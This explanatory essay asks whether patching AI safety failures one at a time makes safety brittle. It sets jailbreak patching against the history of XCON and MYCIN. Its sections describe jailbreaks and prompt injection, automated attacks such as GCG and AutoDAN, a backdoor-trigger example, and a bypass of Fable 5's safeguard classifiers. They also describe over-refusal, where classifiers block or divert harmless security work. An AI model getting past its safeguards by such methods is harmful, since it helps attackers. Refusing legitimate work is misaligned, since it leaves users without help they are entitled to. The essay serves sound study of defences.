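# Whether patching AI safety failures one by one makes safety brittle

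## What a safety patch is and when patching would count as failing

A safety patch is a change to an AI system in response to a specific failure. For example, if someone finds a way to make a chatbot answer a question it ought to refuse, the developer might retrain part of the system, or add a line to its instructions, so that the same trick stops working. The word comes from software, where a patch is a small repair to a program already in use. Researchers sometimes use it more narrowly. *Patcher* (2026) uses "model patching" to mean adjusting the parameters of a deployed model to correct particular failures without full retraining. The broader sense also includes repairs to the filters or written instructions around a model.

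Critics and defenders of patching disagree about what happens as patches accumulate. Critics point to the expert systems of the 1980s, which were programs built from hand-written rules. Some became harder to change as the rules multiplied, and the usual example is XCON, a program for configuring computers. Defenders answer that a neural network, unlike a list of rules, can learn something general from a correction.

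### How a language model learns to refuse

A large language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, that produces text by predicting what comes next, roughly a word at a time. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs the network over billions or trillions of examples, mostly text from the internet. When the network predicts wrongly, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. The network discovers the patterns it uses in the data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, and no programmer writes them down.

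Pre-training gives the model its knowledge and much of its ability, but doesn't reliably teach it which requests to decline. Developers teach this afterwards by fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller, chosen datasets. In one common method, people rate the model's answers and the training favours the kinds of answers they rated well. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) describes safety fine-tuning on examples of requests that break the developer's policy, each paired with the response the developer wants.

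A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Williams-King and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are possible because safety training comes late, after the model has acquired its abilities, and because the model can act on far more kinds of input than any fine-tuning set covers. A request in an unfamiliar form may therefore fall outside the safety examples even though the model can still fulfil it. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defines as single techniques that unlock an entire class of harmful behaviours.

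The standard way to fix a failure through training is adversarial training, in which developers construct attacks that make the model misbehave, then train it to handle them properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that this requires specific examples of the failure. The defence therefore tends to come after the attack. This need for examples is a large part of why safety work takes the form of patches.

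### Where a patch can go

Developers usually patch a model's weights through targeted fine-tuning, which is further training on examples built around a known failure. In December 2025, OpenAI described such an update to the agent in its Atlas web browser. The company's automated testing had found a new class of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. In response, OpenAI released a newly trained model and strengthened the safeguards around it. A weight patch can also be a small trained add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), an add-on of this kind cut the success rate of three known jailbreak methods against one Gemma model from 100% to zero.

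A model uses the same weights for every answer, so changing them to fix one failure can alter its response to any input, including ones unrelated to that failure. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code and that then gave malicious advice about entirely different topics. That fine-tuning was not a safety patch, but it shows that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior on other tasks. The same kind of spillover would be welcome if a patch also led the model to refuse attacks that nobody had tried yet.

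**A safety classifier** is a separate model, usually a smaller one, that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Developers patch it by retraining it, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of its Fable 5 model. A classifier can only block or redirect; Anthropic's, for instance, pass blocked requests to a less capable model. The main model answers everything else exactly as it did before, so a classifier patch can withhold the model's other answers but can't make them worse. The main model also keeps its dangerous ability, which anyone who gets past the classifier can use. To allow for some jailbreaks, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak may then get answers only to requests within that margin, which are of little use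 to an attacker.

Developers can patch a model without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the text they place ahead of the user's message. In July 2025, according to The Decoder, xAI took its chatbot Grok offline after it made extremist statements, and replaced the lines in the system prompt that the company held responsible. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that xAI also changed the prompt when its Grok 4 model began siding with Elon Musk's published opinions. The system prompt accompanies every conversation, so a new line can affect any answer, but only as far as the model follows it. Williams-King and colleagues note that the prompt and the user's message reach the model as one string of text with no strict boundary between them, and that the model sometimes follows the user's text over the developer's.

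### How an expert system works

An expert system is a program that reaches conclusions by applying if-then rules, which its builders write down from human experts. The full set of rules is the rule base. A toy version for diagnosing cars might have three:

- Rule 1: if the engine will not turn over and the headlights are dim, then the battery is weak.
- Rule 2: if the battery is weak and more than five years old, then replace the battery.
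- Rule 3: if the battery is weak and no more than five years old, then check the alternator.

A driver enters that the engine will not turn over, the headlights are dim, and the battery is two years old. These facts meet the conditions of Rule 1, so it fires and adds the fact that the battery is weak. Rule 2 does not fire, but the conditions of Rule 3 are now met, so it fires and the program advises the driver to check the alternator.

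Suppose the alternator is fine and the problem was corrosion on the battery terminals. A mechanic adds Rule 4: if the battery is weak and the terminals are corroded, then clean the terminals. The next time such a car comes in, Rules 3 and 4 both fire and the program gives two pieces of advice. Someone has to decide which rule takes precedence, perhaps by adding "and the terminals are clean" to Rule 3, and then has to notice that Rule 2 needs the same change. This takes a minute with four rules, but with thousands, the person making the change must first find out which other rules depend on "the battery is weak".

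A rule of this kind has no effect on cases outside its conditions. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes weights that affect every input, and only testing can show which other cases have changed. Some AI safety work still relies on written rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier that starts from what the company calls a constitution, a set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. Staff rewrote those rules to exempt harmless uses in detail, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. The people who maintained expert systems also wrote exceptions by hand, so the comparison with those systems holds to some extent even where a neural network makes every decision.

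### Three questions to measure

Whether patching works is a question about trends. For a system that has received *n* patches, one can ask:

1. What share of unseen failures remains?
2. How much ordinary use has been lost?
3. What does the next patch cost?

The share of unseen failures that remain after patching depends on each patch's reach. A patch's reach is the share of failures it stops among those not used to make it. If every patch stops the same fraction *r* of the unseen failures still open, then (1 − *r*)ⁿ of the original unseen failures remain after *n* patches. After twenty patches, about 36% remain if the reach is 5%, and 98% remain if it is 0.1%. A patch that treats only the symptom has a reach near the low end of this range. *Patcher* gives the example of a model with a secret trigger planted during its training, where correcting the one prompt that a user reported can leave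 the trigger working everywhere else.

Some real patches will block a wider range of attacks than others, and attackers adapt. A fair test therefore has to include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. Almost any programme of patching, good or bad, will lower the attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour) on an old list of jailbreaks, because the developer has trained against that list.

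Patches can make a model less useful for ordinary requests. Over-refusal means declining or blocking a harmless request, and engineers call it a false positive when a classifier does it. A regression is anything that worked before a change and fails after it, including a new over-refusal, a drop in the quality of the model's code, or an old jailbreak that starts working again. Small losses compound, so if each patch blocked a further 0.2% of the harmless requests still getting through, a hundred patches would block about 18% of them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers against new threats. Later changes can recover some of the loss. The rewritten biology classifier cut the number of biology-related requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, though the earlier version had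 blocked nearly all of them.

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measures both reach and over-refusal. It uses 400 failures, 50 from each of eight open models, and includes only prompts that the model had answered harmfully. The local test pairs each failure with 19 harmful variants (rewordings, translations, misspellings) and ten harmless neighbours, five with the same structure as the original and five that reuse its alarming words. A precise repair makes the model refuse the original and all its variants but still answer the neighbours.

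Canesse and colleagues ran the test on four methods of activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. With one method on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, refusals of the harmful prompts rose from 31% to 82%, but the share of harmless neighbours that the model still answered fell from 97% to 71%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, dropped by only 0.07 of a point, so a developer who checked only the exam would have thought the repair had almost no side effects. The harmful variants are close relatives of the original, so a high score on them is little evidence of resistance to attacks that work on a different principle. Canesse and colleagues also leave open how repairs interfere with one another, and how losses add up, when there are many repairs, which is what the *n* in the three questions is about.

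Cost is the hardest of these to observe from outside. It includes staff time to understand a failure, new training data, computing, and retesting everything that earlier patches fixed. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The attacker's costs also matter. Williams-King and colleagues argue that a defender cannot stay ahead if a new attack takes far fewer resources than a new defence.

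Patching has collapsed when undiscovered failures stay common while the system becomes less useful and each new patch takes more work. Accumulating patches is healthy when undiscovered failures become rarer while the system's usefulness and the work per patch hold steady. Many cases fall between these two. For example, a developer might find new failures at a steady rate for years and fix each one with the same amount of work, which would be tedious and perhaps dangerous but would not be collapse. A drop in failures means little unless we also know how much usefulness ordinary users lost, since a system that refuses every request has no failures but is useless.

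There are three main views of where patching leads. Williams-King and colleagues think that patches accumulate as "bandaids", each covering one attack but leaving many similar ones open, and that attackers will keep winning until developers build models for safety from the beginning. Others think patching makes cumulative progress, because a model trained on some failures can generalise to failures that were not in its training. OpenAI expects the work to be endless but manageable. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), it called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and put its hopes in finding and fixing new attacks quickly.

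## How rule-based expert systems became hard to maintain

XCON began as a research program called R1. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. DEC's technical editors checked each order by hand for missing or incompatible parts. The company had tried and failed several times to automate the job with conventional programs. R1 added whatever an order was missing and drew diagrams showing where each of the 90 or so components of a typical system should go. DEC's manufacturing staff began using it regularly in January 1980.

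John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University led the work. According to his paper *The Formative Years* (1981), the first version took about three months of one person's time and had 250 rules, enough to configure simple orders. To extend it, the team ran more orders through the program and showed the results to DEC's experts. At this stage, when an expert spotted a mistake, the team wrote a rule to correct it and usually several more for related situations the expert had mentioned. Within five months the program had 750 rules. McDermott was surprised that special situations needed twice as many rules as the basic task.

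In late 1979 six experts checked R1's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC's staff expected the program to handle at least 90% of orders correctly before long. But between May and December 1980, the factories reported problems with about 40% of the orders processed. Some of these reports were mistaken, and others came from bad component data or errors in entering the order. Wrong or missing rules accounted for roughly two fifths of the reports, so about one order in six exposed a fault in the rules. McDermott attributed this to R1 having processed only a tiny fraction of the orders that customers could place.

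The program did get much better. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) reported in *Expert Systems* that XCON, DEC's name for the production version, was configuring over 97% of the orders for VAX-11 computers. By then DEC had put more than 50 person-years into it. DEC estimated that it saved about $40 million a year, according to *Configuring the Computer System*, a University of Auckland course text that draws on an account by DEC staff.

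### Twelve changed rules a day

XCON's rule base grew almost continuously, apart from one early rewrite. Two of the later counts come from *R1 And Beyond* (1984), by Polit, a DEC engineer, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen. The counts published between 1984 and 1987 may be somewhat older than their publication dates.

| Date | Rules | Source |
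|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| Published 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| Published 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| Published 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | University of Auckland |

Soloway and colleagues added that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. Each change could in principle disrupt any other rule, and there were about 19.2 million possible pairs of rules.

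Most of those pairs never interact, so 19.2 million is only an upper bound. A rule for memory boards and a rule for arranging cabinets on the customer's floor are unlikely ever to affect each other. XCON's designers also divided the work into subtasks, and most rules could fire only during their own subtask. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) proposed a way to count the real connections between rules. They maintained a rule base that translated astronomers' observing plans into scheduling data for the telescope. They treated one rule as connected to another when something it does matches one of the other's conditions. Dividing the number of these links by the number possible gives a measure of how tangled a rule base is, though they had not yet built the tool to do the counting. If each of XCON's rules fed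 ten others, there would be 62,000 links, less than 0.2% of the 38 million possible when each direction counts separately, but a maintainer would still have had to find out which ten rules each one fed.

### How a correct rule can spoil an old one

Suppose a rule base for filling computer cabinets contains two rules, and one power supply can feed four disk drives:

- Placement rule: if a disk drive has no position yet, then put it in the lowest free slot and add one to the count of drives that need power.
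- Power rule: if more than four drives need power, then add a second power supply.

An engineer points out that drives with removable disks belong at the top of the cabinet, where operators can reach them. So a maintainer adds a third:

- Removable-disk rule: if a disk drive has no position yet and its disk is removable, then put it in the highest free slot.

The new rule is correct, and a test order with one removable drive comes out as the engineer wanted. But when the conditions of two rules both hold, the language R1 was written in gives precedence to the more specific one, so for removable drives the new rule fires before the placement rule. The drive then has a position, the placement rule no longer applies, and nothing adds the drive to the count. An order for five drives, two of them removable, used to get a second power supply. Now the count stops at three, and the factory receives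 a plan for five drives on one supply, even though the power rule is unchanged and still correct.

Additions did not always cause this kind of trouble. McDermott reported that in 1980 his team gave R1 two large new abilities, one needing about 100 rules, with virtually no change to the existing rules. R1 had well under a thousand rules at the time, and the people extending it had mostly written it. By 1987 neither was true. *Configuration Expert Systems* (Neumann, 1988), which summarises the study by Soloway and colleagues, reports that XCON's developers found it increasingly difficult to make rules fire in the proper order. Over the years they had used various tricks to force the order, and some rules covered more than one situation. A developer who changed a rule could not be sure what its author had meant it to do.

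The University of Auckland text reproduces one XCON rule in full, with comments on each condition. The rule puts a particular type of disk drive into the top space of a disk cabinet, and it has 14 conditions, compared with an XCON average of about six. One condition excludes five computer models, and another excludes a variant of the cabinet. At least six others only control when the rule runs, for example by checking that certain other drives have already been placed and that every space in another kind of cabinet is full. Someone who later changes how those other drives are placed would need to know that this rule depends on their placement.

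### The myth of modularity

The builders of early expert systems expected them to be easy to maintain. Because no rule calls another directly, they thought a maintainer could add or remove rules one at a time. They called this property modularity. Randall Davis, who worked on the medical program MYCIN at Stanford University, defined it as the ability to change any part without causing unanticipated changes to the others.

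MYCIN diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended drugs. Its rules were seldom certain, so each had a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how far the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. MYCIN's builders had assumed that an expert could write new rules without looking at the existing ones. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in their account of the project, explains that this was not always possible. Some experts could set a certainty factor only by comparing the new rule with others on the same subject. Experts sometimes also needed to understand how the program would combine the new rule with others, which the builders had hoped to spare them.

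*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), first presented in the 1980s, showed that the problem was more basic than inconvenience to experts. The paper distinguishes two kinds of modularity. A rule base has syntactic modularity if someone can add or delete a rule without rewriting the others and the program still runs. It has semantic modularity if the other rules also stay valid. Rule bases are syntactically modular by design, and people had wrongly assumed that this made them semantically modular too.

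For uncertain rules, semantic modularity requires that a piece of evidence *E* always has the same effect on belief in a hypothesis *H*, whatever other evidence *e* is already known. This can be written as CF(*H*, *E*, *e*) = CF(*H*, *E*, ∅), where CF is the certainty factor and ∅ means that nothing else is known. Heckerman and Horvitz tested this with two urns, one holding one white ball and two black balls, and the other holding two white balls and one black ball. A person draws balls from one of the urns without knowing which it is and without putting them back. Consider the rule "if the second ball is black, then this is the mostly black urn". If the first ball was also black, this must be the mostly black urn, because the other has only one black ball, so the certainty factor should be 1. If the first ball was white, a black second ball is twice as likely from the mostly black urn as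 from the other, and Heckerman and Horvitz's formula gives a certainty factor of 0.5. No single certainty factor for the rule is therefore right in both cases.

Heckerman and Horvitz give another example, taken from Kim and Pearl, that is closer to what happens when someone adds a rule. Mr. Holmes hears that his burglar alarm is ringing. A rule linking alarms to burglaries gives him good reason to suspect one. Then he remembers that an earthquake once set the alarm off, and hears on the radio that one has just happened. The alarm is now much weaker evidence of a burglary, so someone who adds earthquake rules to the program would also have to adjust the burglary rule. Heckerman and Horvitz proved that semantic modularity holds only under very restrictive conditions, and concluded that uncertain rules in practical systems rarely have it.

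Their argument fits MYCIN better than XCON. They held that rules that are certain stay valid when others are added, and configuration rarely involves uncertainty. A rule about which cabinet holds which drive was either right or wrong. XCON's difficulty came from the order of its actions. In the cabinet example, every rule remained true but the program still went wrong. So the two best-known rule bases of the period lost their modularity for different reasons, and removing uncertainty from the rules would not have been enough to restore it.

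### Rules without reasons

William Clancey ran into another problem when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. He had expected students to be able to learn from the rules, which worked well enough for giving advice, but GUIDON could not justify them because MYCIN did not record how the ideas in a rule fitted together. The experts' general approach to diagnosis was also only implicit, for instance in the order of a rule's conditions.

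One of MYCIN's rules, in effect, barred giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule contained the drug and the age but not the reason, which is that tetracycline can permanently stain developing teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can see that the age limit is approximate, and that stained teeth may be worth accepting if no other drug will save the child's life. A maintainer who has only the rule can't tell which exceptions are safe to add. XCON's developers had the same problem when they could no longer work out what an old rule was for. Writing the reason beside each rule would have helped them, but each rule would have taken longer to write.

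### Getting knowledge in

Writing rules was already slow. While building a chemistry program called DENDRAL in the 1960s, Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, and his Stanford colleagues found that their main difficulty was putting an expert's knowledge into the program. This became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. It arises partly because experts can't simply list what they know. McDermott concluded that DEC's experts could supply much of their knowledge only after seeing the mistakes R1 made without it. For two of R1's subtasks, the experts swore they had told the team everything, but they were wrong.

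*Knowledge Engineering* describes the cycle that MYCIN's builders settled into. An expert proposed a change, and a knowledge engineer (the person who turned expertise into rules) made it. The engineer then reran old cases to see whether any answers had changed. If they had, the two discussed what to do. If not, the expert tried new cases until one went wrong, and the cycle began again. The team considered the time this took one of the key problems in building an expert system. To speed it up, they stored a library of test cases that the computer could run overnight, listing every difference a change had made to the program's advice. Software developers now call this regression testing.

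They also wrote tools to find faults in the rules themselves. One tool compared each new rule with existing rules on the same subject and reported two kinds of conflict: pairs with identical conditions but contradictory conclusions, and pairs with the same conclusion in which one rule's conditions included all of the other's. These checks could find a problem before any test case did. They would not have caught the missing power supply, because the placement rule and the removable-disk rule have different conditions and put the drive in different places.

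DEC had as much trouble training people to maintain XCON as it had with the rules themselves. Most of the engineers who took over the system had no background in AI, and they needed about a year and a good deal of help from Carnegie-Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC later set up a 14-week training course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, largely to produce people who could maintain such programs.

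Despite all this effort, expert systems remained brittle. They did well on the cases their builders had foreseen and failed abruptly just outside them. Bobrow and colleagues pointed out that MYCIN had no model of how a disease causes its symptoms, and that the knowledge in programs like it often came with no statement of its limits. Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, blamed the lack of common sense, and liked to say that a medical program given the description of a rusty old car might diagnose measles. A specialist rule could patch that case, but the program still couldn't tell a car from a patient.

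In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, the largest attempt to fix both the bottleneck and the brittleness. Its staff set out to write down by hand the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. Lenat hoped that after enough of this the program could learn most of the rest by reading. To keep new entries from disrupting old ones, Cyc's designers divided the knowledge into contexts, each consistent within itself but allowed to contradict the others. The staff entered millions of statements, and the project was still running when Lenat died in 2023. Cyc showed that people could maintain a very large hand-built knowledge base for decades, but it did not fix the bottleneck, because reading had not replaced writing entries by hand.

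### A smaller system with the same trouble

Rule bases much smaller than XCON's could also become hard to maintain. GARVAN-ES1, at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, interpreted the results of thyroid blood tests. It went into routine use in 1984 and produced about six thousand interpretations a year. Its developers kept correcting it while it was in use. By the time it had about 650 rules covering sixty diagnoses, it had become difficult to maintain, and they could add only about two rules a day.

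The developers then rebuilt it with ripple-down rules, a method that adds each correction as an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer. The new version had about 550 rules, each simpler than the old ones, and the developers could now write about ten an hour. Both versions covered the same subject with handwritten rules, and the new one had only slightly fewer of them, so most of the earlier slowness must have come from how the old rules depended on one another. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because its developers already knew from the first version what the rules had to cover, but that head start is unlikely to fully explain such a large speedup.

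### Whether XCON collapsed

DEC was rewriting XCON even though the program still worked. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, called its maintenance a "nightmare" but granted that its performance was satisfactory, as Soloway and colleagues had also reported.

XCON showed only one of the three signs of collapse, the increasing work needed for each change. Its error rate fell substantially between 1980 and 1986, and it became more useful as it handled more kinds of computer. Bobrow and colleagues described the cost of maintaining it as high "but very worthwhile" given what it saved.

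DEC's remedy was a new language for writing the rules, called RIME. In the old language, developers had to control the order of steps through the conditions of individual rules. RIME let them state the order explicitly by assigning each rule to a named subtask and choosing a standard method for that subtask, such as proposing options, eliminating the unsuitable ones, applying one and then checking the result. RIME also supplied templates so that developers would write rules of the same kind in the same way. Soloway and colleagues evaluated RIME while DEC was still writing the new version of the system, so their study doesn't show how much maintenance costs fell in practice.

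McDermott's team had already rewritten R1 in early 1980, spending four months of work to re-create it in an improved version of its language. They dropped about 300 of the 750 rules, half of them because the team could now merge duplicates, replace several special cases with one general rule, or find a simpler method. The new version had only 500 rules, even with some new abilities. McDermott thought that adding knowledge piece by piece was unavoidable in such a field, that it was likely to leave a rule base convoluted, and that a program like R1 would probably need more than one rewrite. On that view, a rewrite is a normal part of working by patches, and the rule base is in danger only if its owners lack the resources for one or no longer understand the program well enough to carry it out.

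Other large expert systems avoided the worst of this. In *Maintainability techniques in developing large expert systems*, Prerau, Gunderson and colleagues (1990) reported that COMPASS's developers had successfully used several techniques to keep it easy to change. COMPASS was a large, complex program that helped maintain a telephone exchange.

Much of XCON's maintenance consisted of updating its rules for DEC's new computers and components, rather than fixing mistakes. DEC estimated that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, according to *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993). That paper describes a configurator that AT&T built for its telephone equipment with a different technique, and some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast. Bobrow and colleagues also broke down the roughly 2,500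 rules that DEC had added to XCON's first version by 1986. About 35% were for new types of computer, about 15% were for new tasks such as laying out cables, and the other half refined what the program already did.

Product changes can thus explain much of why DEC changed so many rules each year, but not why a change of the same size became harder to make. The order of firing and the forgotten purposes of old rules help explain that. Heavy maintenance was also normal for software of every kind. A 1981 survey of American businesses found that maintenance took half of all programming and analysis effort. AI developers write patches in response to failures and attacks, not a new catalogue of parts, so XCON's 12 changed rules a day are a poor guide to how many patches a language model will need. The growing difficulty of each change is a closer parallel to AI patching.

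The market for expert systems shrank at the end of the 1980s. Maintenance costs probably contributed, but there were other causes, so the decline does not prove that the rule bases had failed, though people often treat it as proof. Forecasters had expected revenue from expert systems to grow about two-hundredfold between 1981 and 1990, which few technologies could have achieved. Bobrow and colleagues warned of unrealistic expectations in 1986. Many companies also built their systems on Lisp machines, specialised computers for AI programming, and the market for these collapsed in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up. DEC still kept extending XCON, whose rule base passed 10,000 rules in 1988.

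## How jailbreaks have been found and patched

People began sharing jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. From early 2023, a website called JailbreakChat collected them. Anyone could upload one, and visitors voted on whether it worked. The site specialised in universal jailbreaks, reusable texts that a user could attach to almost any forbidden question.

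Developers trained their models to resist known jailbreaks, and users moved on to others. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) traced this turnover through archived copies of the site. They found 76 distinct jailbreaks that first appeared at various points in 2023, with new favourites displacing old ones over the year.

### How fast a jailbreak detector goes stale

Piet and colleagues wanted to know how long a safety classifier trained on early jailbreaks would keep working. AI companies keep their users' traffic private, so the team built a substitute dataset covering February to December 2023. It had 19,650 harmless requests, taken from real conversations with a chatbot, and about 3,900 jailbreaks. Roughly 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the team checked these by hand. The team simulated the other 3,000 by drawing ten jailbreaks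 for each day from JailbreakChat's list, favouring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest, and adding a different harmful question to each.

The team then fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month of data and tested it on the rest. They set its threshold so that it flagged only one harmless request in a thousand. At first it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it was missing 5.5%. Over the whole test it missed about 4%. Retraining it every week cut that to 0.3%, with no increase in false positives.

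The retraining needed no further human labelling. Each week the classifier labelled the new requests as jailbreaks or harmless, and the team trained the next version on those labels as if they were all correct. This can work when jailbreaks change slowly, because most new ones still resemble old ones enough for the classifier to detect them, and it can learn their unfamiliar features before the next change. It works less well if the first version has learned too little. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed when the classifier flags 0.3% of harmless requests.

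| Retraining | Starting with one week of human labels | Starting with one month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Weekly, using the classifier's own labels | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Weekly, using correct labels | 0.2% | 0.2% |

When the team started with one week of labels and retrained only every two months, the classifier's own labels gave no improvement at all.

These results are encouraging for patching. The share of missed jailbreaks stayed low, harmless users were not blocked more often, and nobody had to label new examples. However, retraining took more compute each time, because each version trained on all the data collected so far. The team tried to reduce this by retraining only on the half of the data that the classifier was least sure about, but the resulting classifier missed slightly more jailbreaks than one that was never retrained. They warned that the growing dataset could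 become a problem over several years.

The test was also easier than real use in some ways. Most of the jailbreaks came from 76 texts, so a classifier retrained on one week's data had already been trained on many of the next week's jailbreaks. This repetition is plausible because people do copy popular jailbreaks, but it makes retraining look more effective than it would be against attackers who write their own. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier, so they did not test adaptive attacks.

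The retrained classifier was brittle in the same way as expert systems. It did badly on two kinds of attack it had not been trained on, GCG and AutoDAN, which use a computer to search for text that jailbreaks a model. Among attempts that got a harmful answer, it caught 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN ones.

Piet and colleagues built a second tool to detect new kinds of attack by what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When a prompt gets a harmful answer, the tool separates the reusable part from the harmful question and tries it with ten other harmful questions. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the tool labels the prompt a universal jailbreak. It caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. But it also flagged 1% of harmless requests, ten times as many as the classifier did at its strictest setting, so the team suggested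 using it to alert human analysts to new attacks, who could then add examples to the classifier's training data.

### Fable 5 goes offline

Retraining a separate classifier is much quicker than retraining a large model, and Anthropic relied on this when it had to patch a product that the US government had just restricted. On 9 June 2026, it had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

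Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the cybersecurity safeguards in the month before release. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. According to The Hacker News (2026), one outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's single-message requests for help with cyberattacks.

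The safeguards also affected harmless users from the start. The system passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said happened in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News pointed out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false positive rate. It is also an average over all users, and people who work in security were affected more. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the system had diverted routine work such as incident response and basic forensics.

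On the evening of 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. The order cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter containing the order came from the Commerce Department.

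Anthropic later said that the order came after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its classifiers, so a way past them would understandably worry a government.

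Anthropic replied that this bypass exposed none of those exceptional abilities. It tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic had argued that recalling products over jailbreaks this narrow would essentially halt new model releases across the industry.

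The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the Amazon researchers obtained nothing dangerous. It is weaker evidence about what the same technique might have obtained from Fable 5 on a harder target, and it comes from the company with the most to lose from the ban. Some outside cybersecurity experts also urged the government to lift the ban, according to a 15 June *Infosecurity Magazine* story linked in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). They could want that without thinking the bypass was harmless, since defenders had lost access to the models too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the patch. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

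To patch the flaw, Anthropic trained a new version of the classifier while working closely with the government. The new version blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The 99% figure is for the technique that Anthropic built the patch to stop, so it does not measure how well the patch works against other techniques. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. The blogger paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that many users were convinced the model had become less intelligent. Within a day, an outside benchmarking company showed that the weights were unchanged and that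 a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the patch prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have got the same help from a weaker model. The patch still made things worse for programmers with harmless requests. Anthropic also lost more than two weeks of sales, a large cost for one narrow jailbreak, though the loss came from the government's order rather than from making the patch.

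### Scoring jailbreaks by severity

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious the bypass was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was already drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores for four things:

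- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise. They might raise it if the jailbreak will take a long time to patch, or if it becomes much worse when combined with other unpatched jailbreaks.

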